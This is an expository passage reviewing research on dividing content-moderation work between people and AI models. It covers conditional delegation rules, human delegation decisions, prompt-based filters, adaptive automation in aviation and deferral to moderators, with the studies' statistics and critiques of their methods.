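- "What an idiot" does not contain the word. Nothing happens, even if the model predicts "toxic", unless another rule covers the comment.

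The word "you" was one of the most valuable delegation rules that people in the experiment wrote for Wikipedia comments. Lai and colleagues explain that the model was very good at telling whether "you" was part of an attack or simply referred to someone. The same word would be useless as an AutoModerator rule, because it would report thanks as well as insults.

They scored each person's set of rules in three ways:

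average precision = the mean, over all the rules, of (toxic comments reported under the rule ÷ all comments reported under the rule)

union precision = toxic comments reported under any rule ÷ all comments reported under any rule

reward = toxic comments reported − harmless comments reported

Under a manual rule, the "reported" comments are all those that contain the word, while under a delegation rule they are only those that the model also predicts to be toxic. The table applies the measures to two rules, using invented numbers.

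| | "you" | "idiot" | Both rules together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments with the word | 1,000 | 50 | 1,010 |
| Of these, toxic | 100 | 40 | 107 |
| Precision as a manual rule | 10% | 80% | 10.6% |
| Reward as a manual rule | −800 | 30 | −796 |
| Comments that the model also predicts to be toxic | 90 | 38 | 98 |
| Of these, toxic | 75 | 35 | 82 |
| Precision as a delegation rule | 83.3% | 92.1% | 83.7% |
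| Reward as a delegation rule | 60 | 32 | 66 |

The average precision of the two delegation rules is 87.7%. Their union precision is 83.7%, because the less precise rule, "you", accounts for most of the reported comments. Average precision therefore measures how well a person chooses individual words, while union precision measures the share of all comments reported on the forum that are reported correctly.

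The reward gives correct and wrong reports equal weight, so it is positive whenever more than half of the reported comments are toxic. A forum that thinks a wrong report does three times as much harm as a correct report does good would need a precision above 75%. The two delegation rules would still have a positive score, 82 − 3 × 16 = 34. None of the measures directly penalises rules for the toxic comments they miss. Lai and colleagues argue that finding every toxic comment is often a low priority for volunteers with little time.

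### The experiment with 240 crowdworkers

Lai and colleagues recruited their crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Half of them wrote rules for about 23,000 Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data. The other half wrote rules for about 22,000 Reddit comments, which did not. Within each half, groups of 30 used different versions of the tool:

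- *Predicted labels*: each comment in the search results came with the model's label.
- *Local explanations*: the tool also highlighted the words on which the model had based each "toxic" label.
- *Global explanations*: the tool added a list of the 15 words that the model used most often across all comments.
- *Manual*: people searched and read comments without any information from a model, and their rules reported every comment with the word.

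Each participant had to write at least ten rules. On top of their base pay, they earned 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones, with a maximum bonus of $2. Participants did not learn how accurate the model was. Six failed a check on their ability to recognise toxic comments, leaving 234 in the analysis.

Lai and colleagues chart the precisions without printing them as numbers. Their statistical tests came out as follows:

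| Delegation rules compared with | Wikipedia comments | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, on both precision measures | Better (p < 0.001) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Manual rules, on average precision | Better (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.864) |
| Manual rules, on union precision | Better (p < 0.001) | Worse with global explanations (p = 0.004); otherwise no significant difference |
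| Manual rules, on reward | Better (p = 0.007 or lower) | Worse with global explanations (p = 0.018); otherwise no significant difference |

People with no moderation training therefore made the model more precise on both sites, usually with about ten minutes' work. Whether a forum should prefer this to manual keyword rules depends on how good the model is. On Wikipedia, the model alone beat manual rules, and delegation rules improved it further. On Reddit, the model was so much weaker that restricting it to better regions only matched manual rules.

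The choice of Reddit comments may have made manual rules look unusually good. The dataset came from research on hate speech, and a few slurs were such reliable signs of a toxic comment that reporting every comment that contained one worked very well. For two of these slurs, this earned at least as much reward as checking with the model. A list of slurs would help less on a forum where people mostly insult each other in ordinary words.

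Explanations did not significantly improve the rules on either site, and global explanations did harm on Reddit. The global explanation was a list of words that the model used often, whether or not they led it to correct predictions. Only six of the 15 words on the Reddit list gave higher precision than the model had overall, and "idiot" was not one of them. Yet 34.5% of the people who saw the list made "idiot" a rule, while it was not among the ten most popular rules in any other Reddit group. Lai and colleagues suggest that the list led people to a common swear word that often appears in harmless Reddit comments. But 58.6% of the group with the list chose that word, as did 58.6% of the group with labels only, so it cannot explain why the group with the list did worse. Less popular words such as "idiot" are a likelier cause.

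People also missed much of what the method offers. The most popular rules in every group were swear words, slurs and insults. Manual rules already work best for these words, so the model adds least there. Few people chose ordinary words such as "you" on Wikipedia and "her" on Reddit, though these earned high rewards. "You" was first on the Wikipedia list of global explanations, but it was not among the ten most popular rules in the group that saw the list. People asked to find toxic comments probably think of toxic words, and have to be shown that a harmless word can make a good rule when combined with a model.

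The experiment supports a narrow claim about engagement, that people took more actions when writing delegation rules than when writing manual ones, in all three versions of the tool that included a model. They also wrote slightly more rules, 12.3 with global explanations against 10.6 in the manual group (p = 0.028), although the minimum of ten kept all the groups close together. Explanations mainly saved time. People with global explanations wrote more rules per minute than people with labels alone (p = 0.031), though this matters less if they were copying words from the list.

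Nobody in the study reviewed the comments that fell outside the rules. Lai and colleagues assumed that those comments would stay up, as they do when no AutoModerator rule matches. So the experiment cannot show how accurate the people and the model would be as a team, whether people are attentive when they judge the comments a model does not handle, or whether writing the rules affects their attention. A forum with a review queue would face a harder question than the participants did, because a region is worth delegating only if the model's decisions there are good enough compared with the moderators' own.

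### Can people tell where a model is reliable?

The main objection to conditional delegation is that people may be poor judges of when to trust a model. The crowdworkers' ratings give this some support. On a five-point scale, their average confidence was 3.63 in the model and 3.73 in their rules. Neither rating differed significantly between Wikipedia and Reddit, although the model was far worse on Reddit and the rules there did no better than manual ones.

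Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which people decide, case by case, whether to answer themselves or let a model answer. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019 working paper, 2022 journal version), people identified the object in each of 100 photographs from a choice of ten answers. One group could pass any photograph to an image classifier, knowing that it was 77% accurate but not what it would answer. In the reverse arrangement, the classifier passed a photograph to a person whenever its confidence was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone.

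| Who decided | Participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | none | 77.0% |
| People alone | 149 | 71.7% |
| People who could pass photographs to the classifier | 154 | 74.0% |
| Classifier that passed photographs to people | 146 | 87.0% |

The option to delegate did not significantly improve people's performance (p = 0.120), and they still did worse than the classifier alone. When the classifier delegated, accuracy was 13 points higher than when people did, and close to the 89.9% that a perfect division would have reached. Only three of the 146 people brought the pair's accuracy below that of the classifier alone.

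A second experiment, with 453 people, examined why. Fügener and colleagues asked everyone to rate their certainty in each answer from 1 to 4. They told one group to delegate whenever they rated their certainty below 4, and in another group the software delegated those photographs automatically. Delegation rose from 13.1% of photographs to 34.2% and 33.5% respectively, so people were willing to use the classifier. Accuracy rose slightly, from 74.8% to 76.7% and 77.5%, and only the automatic version was significantly better than no advice (p = 0.048).

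People's certainty rose with their accuracy on the 59 photographs that at least 70% of people could identify, but not on the 41 harder ones. So they kept some photographs that they would get wrong and delegated others that they could identify. Fügener and colleagues say that people lacked *metaknowledge*, or knowledge of what they know. In a third experiment, with 289 people, showing them the correct answer and the classifier's answer after each photograph did not help. Accuracy was 54.4% with this feedback and 53.4% without it.

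The 87.0% figure relies on the fixed-human assumption. The people in that group classified all 100 photographs, and Fügener and colleagues then used their answers only for the photographs on which the classifier had been unsure. The figure therefore does not show how accurate people would be if they saw only those photographs.

This may count less against rules written in advance, because the two tasks call for different knowledge. A person deciding whether to pass on a photograph has to predict their own success without seeing the classifier's answer, while a moderator writing a rule sees the model's labels on real comments and judges whether they are right. Judging the model's answers is probably easier than predicting one's own errors. A rule also covers many comments, so the moderator can check a sample before committing to it.

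Some of the problem remains, however. If moderators are no better at rating their certainty on ambiguous comments than people were on hard photographs, they will misjudge some of the model's labels without noticing. This does little damage if they write rules only for comments whose labels are obvious and leave the ambiguous ones to people. It does more damage if a moderator treats a model's plausible label on an ambiguous comment as evidence that the model can be trusted.

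Checking a sample also takes work. If a moderator reads 20 comments that the model labelled toxic and agrees with 18 of the labels, the estimated precision is 90%, but the true value could easily be between about 70% and 97%. To narrow this to about five points either way, the moderator would have to read roughly 140 comments, which takes 70 minutes per rule at 30 seconds a comment. Conditional delegation needs no labelled dataset because moderators do the labelling informally, but the crowdworkers wrote ten or twelve rules in about ten minutes, so they cannot have done much labelling. Lai and colleagues note that real moderators usually have records of past decisions, which could supply some of these labels.

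Information about the model and the task can improve people's delegation choices. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Spitzer and colleagues gave people contextual information about the AI and the subject area before they decided which cases to delegate. This significantly improved the team's performance, and different kinds of information changed what people delegated. The result is encouraging for rule-writing tools, which exist to provide such information, but information can also mislead people, as the list of words did on Reddit. Knowledge of AI may also matter. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) cites an experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which people who knew more about AI delegated more in line with their own assessments of the task, which helps only if those assessments are right.

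People also carry impressions of a model from one kind of work to another. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 people played farmers who predicted how much water two fictional crops needed. They received a simple rule that made them fairly accurate on one crop, but the other was much harder to predict. People could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI system, which was either as good as possible on both crops or made systematic errors on one of them.

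The system's performance on one crop should not have affected whether people trusted it with the other, but it did. When the system made errors on the hard crop, people delegated less of the easy one, where it was still better than they were. When it made errors on the easy crop, they delegated more of the hard one. Erlei and colleagues conclude that a system's visible failures in one area can discourage people from using it where it works well.

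A moderator might make the same kind of mistake with a model that labels both harassment and spam. If the model does badly on harassment, the moderator may stop using it on spam, even though it might be excellent at that. Rules ought to protect against this, because the moderator can examine each rule's region separately. Lai and colleagues did not test whether moderators do so or decide from a general impression of the model.

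Two of the same researchers measured such impressions directly in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). In the study, 240 people used one simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The assistant was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks, respectively. People worked through ten items per task. Before each item, they chose whether to let the assistant answer. After it, they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

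People did not start afresh with a new task. For every 10 points by which their estimate was higher at the end of one task, their first estimate on the next task was about 3 points higher. They were also slow to learn. The researchers compared each change of belief with the change that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, would have produced:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) ÷ (weight of the prior belief + number of outcomes seen)

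The outcome is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong. The weight is how firmly a person held the starting belief, expressed as a number of earlier observations. Someone who starts at 70% with a weight of nine observations should drop 7 points to 63% after one error, because (0 − 0.70) ÷ (9 + 1) = −0.07. People moved in the right direction, but on average only 52% as far as they should have, so this person would stop at about 66%.

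These beliefs then influenced what people delegated. A 10-point increase in belief in the assistant raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, with people's confidence in their own ability held constant. A 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered the odds by about 14%, with belief in the assistant held constant.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as a departure from rational behaviour, which seems too strict. The assistant was presented as one system, and someone who has watched a system fail at grammar has some reason to doubt its travel plans. Each task also had its own fixed accuracy, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the task from the effect of the assistant's accuracy. The slow updating is more troubling for people who write rules. A moderator who starts with a good opinion of a model will need to see about twice as many errors as the evidence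 warrants before changing it. A tool could reduce this problem by asking moderators to mark a sample of the model's labels and then showing them the count, so that they base their rules on the count instead of their impressions.

None of these experiments used moderators or asked people to write a rule for a whole class of cases. They show that people make poor delegation decisions when all they have is a feeling of certainty or an overall opinion of the model. They are weaker evidence about people who can inspect the model's work on the cases they are about to hand over.

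### Keywords, examples and written instructions

Since 2022, moderators have been able to describe unwanted comments in ordinary language, instead of listing words, and have a language model apply the description. Reddit's Rules Hub works this way. If it let moderators choose between automatic removal and a flag for review for each rule, it would be conditional delegation with regions defined by policy. A forum might then allow automatic removal of advertising and leave every judgement about civility to people.

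Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared written instructions with keyword rules and with labelling examples. Their 37 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no programming experience. Each one imagined running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had attracted a flood of comments, and labelled 100 real comments "keep" or "remove" according to personal taste. Each then spent 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order:

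- In the *label system*, people marked comments one at a time, and a conventional classifier learned from the marks. The system chose the comments about which the classifier was least certain.
- In the *rule system*, a simplified relative of AutoModerator, people combined lists of phrases to include and exclude. The system suggested similar phrases and caught spelling variants.
- In the *prompt system*, people described the comments they wanted to remove, with examples if they wished, and GPT-4 decided which comments fitted.

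The classifiers people built with the three systems did not differ significantly in accuracy, but they made different kinds of mistakes. Rules were 9.7 percentage points more precise than labelling. Prompts caught more of the comments that people wanted to remove, with recall 23.2 points higher than rules and 20.5 points higher than labelling. Prompts also had the highest F1 score, and reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes.

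Participants wanted to remove about 35 of their 100 comments, so the 23.2-point lead in recall means that prompts caught about eight more unwanted comments than rules did. Since accuracy was the same, prompts must also have removed about eight more harmless comments. Prompts and rules would come out about equal under the reward measure of Lai and colleagues, in which one wrong report cancels one right one. Which is better depends on whether a moderator minds more about insults that stay up or harmless comments that are removed.

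Participants' rankings of the three systems showed no significant differences either, and which one they found easiest depended on what they wanted to remove. Labelling suited people who could recognise unwanted comments but not define them, and it was less mentally demanding and less frustrating than writing rules or prompts. Rules worked well for a specific topic or event, such as news of a particular attack. Prompts suited people with a clear but general idea, such as removing calls for violence, where it is difficult to list all the relevant words.

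People had trouble later, when they tried to improve their filters. Precision stopped rising after about two minutes with prompts, and it fell slightly with rules as people added new categories instead of narrowing the old ones. People writing rules could see which phrase had caused a mistake but could not always fix it, because the phrase was harmless in some comments and offensive in others. People writing prompts often could not tell what had gone wrong. One participant's filter removed "Jessica is the best", and another's kept comments that the participant had pasted in as examples of what to remove.

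Some participants responded by making their prompts more like rules. Some told the model to remove comments that call people stupid, dumb or idiots, hoping it would catch misspelt versions without treating every criticism as an insult. This comes close to conditional delegation, since the words limit where the model may act and the model judges what the comment means. Wang and colleagues had kept the systems separate to compare them, and their rule system applied keywords without a model, as in the manual group of the earlier experiment. They recommend tools that combine the approaches, for instance by suggesting a prompt based on the comments a person has labelled.

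The prompt system used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, and newer models are probably better at following detailed instructions. But a better model would not help a person who cannot put a preference into words, or settle what counts as unwanted. For half of the comments in the experiment, the majority in favor of keeping or removing the comment was at most 75%.

A written instruction also differs from a delegation rule in that it tells the model what to remove, whereas the rule records where a person has found the model's decisions to be reliable. A moderator can write a clear policy against misinformation without knowing whether the model can recognise any. One participant in the experiment found that the model's decisions did not match their idea of obvious disinformation. A moderator whose forum relies on written policies therefore still has to find out where the model is reliable,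 by checking its decisions under each policy as they would under each keyword.

Checking must continue after deployment because topics, slang and models change. Moderators often revise their AutoModerator rules for this reason. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), a position paper, proposes recording what people hand over, what they inspect and when they take control back. It argues that people may oversee a model more effectively if they delegate broadly and take back control in time than if they delegate narrowly and inspect nothing. By that standard, a forum whose moderators reread its 50 rules every week could be better supervised than one whose moderators wrote ten rules and never reviewed them, even though the model decides far more comments in the first forum.

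## Adaptive automation: the case for changing the division of work to keep people engaged

Moderators who keep rereading their rules can keep up with new slang and new models, but they may be slower to notice changes in themselves. Someone who is careful in the morning may be tired by late afternoon, or may have stopped paying attention because they rarely have to step in. Researchers on adaptive automation want the division of work to change with people's condition, and they have studied this problem mostly in cockpits and control rooms.

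### Why a fixed division can fail

When a computer takes over a task, someone usually still has to check its work. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, argues that full automation therefore turns a task into an extra monitoring task, and that people are poor at monitoring for long periods. People also tend to check less as the automation becomes more reliable, which researchers call *automation-induced complacency*. Both tendencies contribute to the out-of-the-loop problem.

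Fixed automation can also add work when people are busiest. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, repeat an example from Wiener, who studied cockpit automation in the 1980s. If air traffic control changes the runway in the last minutes of a descent, the pilot has to reprogram the flight computer when there is least time to do it.

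Adaptive automation is meant to even out a person's workload by taking over tasks when they are busy and giving them back when things are quiet. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal as keeping the person within a band of "proper" workload, since attention can slip when there is too little to do, which can be as bad as overload.

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a US Navy report, lists three ways an automated system can change a pilot's work. The system can take over a whole task, take over part of it, or change what the task demands of the pilot, for instance by accepting a spoken command in place of a hand movement.

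### What makes the system switch

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe four kinds of trigger, which designers can also combine:

- *Critical events.* The system switches when something specific happens outside. For example, an aircraft might turn on all its defences when the pilot begins a certain type of attack. Designers can plan this around known tactics, but the system takes no account of how well the pilot is coping.
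- *Measured performance.* The system steps in when a person's results fall below a threshold. This suits the individual, but it can take anything from tens of seconds to many minutes to collect enough results.
- *Physiological signals.* The system uses brain activity, heart rate or pupil size. These change quickly and can be recorded when the person is thinking but not doing anything. In 2007, nobody had reliably shown that the sensors would work in the field.
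- *Models of the operator.* The system switches when a model predicts that people will do badly, such as after a certain time on the task. It treats everyone alike.

In a moderation queue, the triggers might be a surge in comments, a drop in a moderator's accuracy on test comments, a rising heart rate, or the fourth hour of a shift. An air traffic control experiment described in *Evaluation of a decision based invocation strategy* used a more specific measure of performance. The system offered advice when controllers' own actions had added too much complexity to their work.

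Whatever the trigger, the system or the person must have the authority to switch. If the system has it, people may be unable to predict what the automation will do next and may lose track of who is doing what. If the person has it, the automation is more predictable, but the person has another decision to make while already busy. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend starting with arrangements between these two, in which the system asks for permission, or announces a switch and goes ahead unless the person objects. They would let it act without permission when the crew is in danger. They also recommend software that lets people set the conditions for automation before a mission, as the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a US Army helicopter system, already did.

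*Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* tested another compromise with simulated robotic arms. The system changed the division of work automatically by default, but operators could override it when they felt the need and had time. This improved performance compared with fixed, adaptive and adaptable schemes.

### Returning a task for ten minutes

The simplest way to bring people back into the loop is to have them do the task themselves for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while a computer handled the engine-status task, and they had to notice when the computer failed. The researchers compared three arrangements:

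- Everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session.
- In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard took it over.
- In the control groups, the computer kept the task throughout.

All the groups noticed few failures during the first 40 minutes of automation. After the ten minutes of manual work, the two groups that had done it noticed significantly more failures once the computer took over again. This fits the out-of-the-loop explanation, but doing a task by hand also gives people practice in recognising its faults and a change from watching. The experiment cannot separate these effects.

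Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested whether shorter periods of manual control would work if repeated. In her dissertation experiment, 54 students completed four 25-minute sessions. Half of them took over the task for five minutes at a time, with about 20 minutes of automation in between. These students noticed more malfunctions and responded faster while doing the task by hand, but the improvement did not last once the automation resumed.

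Five minutes may be too short. Jones also divided the students among three levels of automation reliability, which left nine people in each condition, so she could easily have missed a modest lasting effect. Still, only a benefit that outlasts the manual period matters for the theory, and the two experiments gave conflicting results about it.

### Helping only at busy times

Adaptive automation can also help people when they are overloaded. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo summarise a 1997 experiment by Hilburn and colleagues with military air traffic controllers. The controllers had a decision aid that worked out the best descent path for each aircraft. It was available all the time, only in heavy traffic, or only in light traffic. The controllers' pupil size and heart-rate variability indicated the lowest workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic.

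Having the aid available more often made work harder, probably because reading and checking its advice takes effort that is only worthwhile when there are many aircraft to deal with. The measurements cover only the controllers' workload, though, and do not show that they directed traffic any better.

An experiment with simulated military robots also measured performance. Each participant supervised an unmanned aircraft and a ground vehicle, answered radio messages, and watched a map for changes to its icons. In one condition, participants identified targets in the aircraft task by hand. In a second condition, software took over this task at a fixed point in the mission. In the adaptive condition, the software took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map.

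People noticed more of the map changes and reported less workload with either kind of automation than without it. They noticed the most changes in the adaptive condition. The software did nothing to the map, so the gain must have come from the attention people no longer had to give to identifying targets. The result suggests that a system can use a person's performance on one task to decide when to help with another.

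Kaber and Riley also based their trigger on a second task, in a 1999 experiment that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite. They estimated people's workload from their performance on that task and gave them computer help accordingly. This improved performance on the main task, acquiring targets.

### Which parts of the work to automate

The benefit also depends on what the computer takes over. In Hancock's experiment, 12 pilots flew a simulator while following a flight path, monitoring gauges and attacking targets on the ground. Under full automation, the computer found each target, identified it and fired. Partial automation worked the same way, except that the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots followed the flight path more accurately with either form of automation than with none. But they responded to the gauges faster under partial automation than under full, even though full automation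 left them with less to do.

Pilots under full automation still had to attend to the targets, because Hancock had told them to keep watching and to count how many the computer destroyed correctly. Pilots who still had to fire the weapon had a reason to follow what was happening. Hancock concludes that designers should not automate everything that can be automated.

Other experiments compared automation that provides information with automation that recommends a decision. In a battlefield simulation by Rovira and colleagues, described by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, people chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy unit. Correct recommendations helped more than information did, but wrong ones sharply reduced accuracy, whether people had seen one recommendation, three or a ranked list of every option. Wrong information did not have this effect. Wrong recommendations did more harm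 when the system was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, because people trusted the more reliable system more. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo therefore recommend a high level of automation for collecting and analysing information and only a moderate level for decisions, unless the system is almost perfectly reliable.

Simulations of air traffic control also suggest that the value of adaptive automation varies with the type of function automated. The Navy report recommends automating the more difficult or less rewarding tasks, because pilots are inclined to do the easier and more rewarding ones anyway. It also recommends making the remaining tasks about equally difficult, so that pilots pay attention to all of them.

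### Brain signals or a button

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues examined who should do the switching. They ran two NASA-funded experiments with 40 students each and analysed the data from 36 in each. The students kept a moving circle on a target with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level by operating pumps, and watched four gauges for faults that the automation had missed. Only the joystick task switched between automatic and manual. After each of three 15-minute periods, the students had to recall the readings on several other dials, to test their awareness of the situation.

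In the first experiment, software switched the joystick task according to electrical signals from the student's scalp. It calculated an engagement index every two seconds from the last 20 seconds of recording:

engagement index = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Alpha, beta and theta are the shares of the signal's power in three frequency bands. The beta band has the highest frequencies and is associated with alertness. If beta is 20% of the total and the other two make up 80%, the index is 5. If beta rises to 30%, the index is about 8.6. The system compared the index with the student's average during practice and switched the task to keep engagement steady, giving the student more to do when the index was too low and less when it was too high.

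In the second experiment, students chose when to automate the joystick task. Pressing the space bar automated it for ten seconds, the average length of an automatic period in the first experiment.

Each experiment also had a control group, in which every student received the same schedule of switches as a student in the main group. The two groups therefore differed only in whether the switches depended on the student's own brain signals or wishes.

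| Who determined the switches | Joystick error | Fuel error | Faults noticed | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own brain signals | 29.8 | 159.8 | 86.6% | 58.6 |
| Control group for brain signals | 28.1 | 146.3 | 77.1% | 63.3 |
| Own button presses | 33.6 | 182.8 | 88.8% | 73.5 |
| Control group for button presses | 27.2 | 127.7 | 81.7% | 60.5 |

Switching by brain signals did not significantly improve any of these measures, though it seemed to help students with complacent attitudes to automation on the recall test. These students recalled fewer readings than the others when the switches followed someone else's schedule, but not when they followed the students' own brain signals (p = 0.015). This evidence is weak because the groups had about nine people each and this was one of many tests. Earlier studies had reported better performance with brain signals, but Bailey and colleagues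 point out that some of them compared the system with one designed to push engagement to extremes. That comparison may only show that switching at the wrong times does harm.

Students who had the button made 43% more error on the fuel task than their control group (p = 0.002) and rated their workload 13 points higher (p = 0.016). Since the control group had the same help at the same times, the extra error and workload must have come from having to watch their own performance, decide when to ask for help, and press the button. Most students kept the automation on only about 7% of the time. Those who used it more had more joystick error and higher workload, which Bailey and colleagues attributed to distraction. But students who were struggling also had more reason to press the button.

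Bailey and colleagues emphasise that workload was 20% lower with brain signals than with the button, but this compares students from two separate experiments. The gap also reflects the button's effect more than that of the brain signals. Students with the button rated their workload 13 points above their control group, while students with brain signals rated theirs less than five points below their control group, which was not a significant difference.

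Other research does not settle whether the person or the system should control the switching. Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, reviewed 14 studies, mostly of cars and aircraft. One found that people performed better when the system controlled the switching, but reported lower workload, more awareness and more trust when they controlled it themselves. The workload result is the opposite of what Bailey and colleagues found. Another study found that system control was better for both performance and workload. A third did not find that either kind of control could maximise performance while maintaining awareness.

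Switching causes problems under both arrangements. Saghafian and colleagues report that workload is highest when the division of work changes, and that too many adjustments disrupt people and worsen their performance. Hancock calls these "hand-over" costs and considers them the main obstacle to dividing a task by switching it back and forth over time.

### Deferral compared with adaptive automation

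Deferral and adaptive automation both leave part of the work to a machine, but they divide different things on different grounds.

| | Adaptive automation | Learning to defer | Conditional delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people and machines divide | Usually a continuous task, over time | Separate cases | Separate cases |
| Usual basis for the division | The person's workload, performance or physical state, or outside events | Whether the model or the person is more likely to be right on the case | Where people have found the model reliable |
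| Who initiates it | The system; in adaptable automation, the person | The system, for each case | People, before deployment |
| When the basis changes | During the work | When engineers retrain the model or change a threshold | When people edit the rules |
| What people see of the automated work | Usually all of it, because they monitor it | Usually none of it | Usually none of it, unless they check |

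Learned deferral is system-initiated, like adaptive automation, because the model sends comments to a moderator without the moderator requesting them. But the usual deferral rule responds only to the comment, so, like a critical-event trigger, it takes no account of how the person is doing. By the standards of human-factors research, this is still static function allocation, since a moderator who has been working for seven hours receives the same comments as one who has just started.

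Conditional delegation is person-initiated, like adaptable automation, but people settle the division in advance. The most similar practice in aviation is setting conditions for automation before a mission. A moderator who has already written the rules does not have to decide, while reading comments, when to ask the model for help, and so avoids the burden that the students with the space bar had. But the rules cannot adjust if the moderator turns out to be more tired or busier than expected.

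Deferral also goes against the Navy's advice to automate difficult tasks, because it usually leaves people with the hard comments. The Navy gave this advice because pilots juggling several tasks neglect the hard ones. The advice does not transfer directly to a moderator, who sees one comment at a time and cannot choose an easier task instead, but who can still hurry through a difficult comment.

### What carries over to deferral

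Controlling the automation would probably burden moderators too. Moderators who could change the threshold whenever they liked would have to judge their own performance while reading comments, as the students had to while working the pumps. The burden would be smaller, since a moderator might change a threshold once or twice a day and can stop between comments to do it. A platform could reduce it further by suggesting changes for the moderator to accept or refuse.

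The case for giving help at busy times applies only partly to comment moderation. The controllers' aid left every decision to them, but a platform that lowers its threshold to clear a backlog lets the model decide comments it is less sure about, so the lighter workload may come with lower accuracy. Comments can also wait, unlike aircraft, so overload in a moderation queue may cause delays before it causes mistakes.

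The findings about monitoring apply to anyone who checks the cases the model keeps, but most do not apply to moderators who review only deferred comments and never see the model's decisions.

Hand-over problems should mostly disappear as well, because a moderator who opens a deferred comment starts a new case, while a pilot who takes back the controls has only a few seconds to find out the aircraft's height, speed and direction. Some cases do have a history, such as a long argument between two users, and the moderator may then have to reconstruct what the model has already handled. Brain-signal switching would help even less, because it failed to improve performance on the kind of task researchers designed it for, and moderators already have natural breaks between comments.

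It is harder to say whether a temporary return to manual work would help. In a moderation queue, this would mean sending moderators every comment for a while, including the ones the model normally keeps. Moderators have no automation to monitor, so any benefit would have to come from keeping them familiar with ordinary comments or giving them some variety. Neither the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues nor Jones's tested that, and Jones's result suggests that any gain may end when the manual period does.

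Trying it would take little time. In the queue described earlier, the model keeps 80% of comments and moderators need about 30 seconds for each one they review. A moderator who spent ten minutes on the full queue would see about 20 comments, 16 of which the model would normally have decided. Even if the moderator's attention did not improve, the platform could use the human decisions on those 16 comments to update its deferral rule.

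## Do people do better on cases a model selects for them?

*Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) found that people who labelled photographs a model had passed to them were more accurate, more satisfied and more confident than people who labelled randomly chosen photographs. Hemmer and colleagues concluded that delegation by a model improves people's performance. The experiment does not establish this, because the model also gave people easier photographs.

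### An experiment with 196 people

Each photograph showed one of 16 things, such as a bear, a boat or an aeroplane, with enough visual noise that both people and models made mistakes. The dataset had 1,200 photographs, with labels from 145 crowdworkers, and Hemmer and colleagues kept 240 of the photographs for testing. They used the shortcut that Raghu and colleagues had proposed in 2019, in which one network labels the photographs and another predicts whether a person would be right.

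They recruited 210 people online and paid each $1.50 for about ten minutes' work. After dropping 13 who failed attention or comprehension checks and one with missing data, they had 196. Each person labelled 20 photographs in one of three conditions:

- *Delegation*: people labelled a random sample of the test photographs that the model had delegated. They knew that an AI system was deciding which photographs to label itself and which to pass on. They also saw five photographs that the AI had already labelled.
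- *Hidden delegation*: people labelled photographs from the same delegated set, but the instructions did not mention the AI.
- *Human alone*: people received the same instructions as the hidden group and labelled a random sample of all the test photographs.

| | Delegation | Hidden delegation | Human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs labelled correctly | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction with the task (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
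| Belief in own ability (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

Both delegation groups scored significantly higher than the human-alone group on all three measures. The model alone got 75.8% of the test photographs right, but only 60% of those it delegated. Hemmer and colleagues calculated a team accuracy of 80.0% by combining people's results on the delegated photographs with the model's results on the rest. People scored 24.5 points higher than the model on the delegated photographs, which made the team about four points more accurate than the model alone. These figures imply that the model delegated about one photograph in six.

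The group that knew about the delegation was only 0.8 points more accurate than the hidden group (p = 0.932), and the two groups' ratings were also very close. This is the experiment's cleanest comparison because both groups labelled photographs from the same set. If the groups were about equal in size, the true effect of knowing could plausibly be anywhere from a three-point loss to a five-point gain. A three-point loss would matter little in the queue of 1,000 comments, where the team had a margin of 19 points. But the message was minimal, and one that explained why the model had delegated a photograph, or what label it favoured, might affect people differently.

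### Easier photographs or better work

The people working alone labelled a sample of all the photographs, including kinds that the system would have left to the model. The other two groups labelled only photographs on which the system predicted that people would do better than the model, so they would have scored higher even if everyone in the study had worked with the same care.

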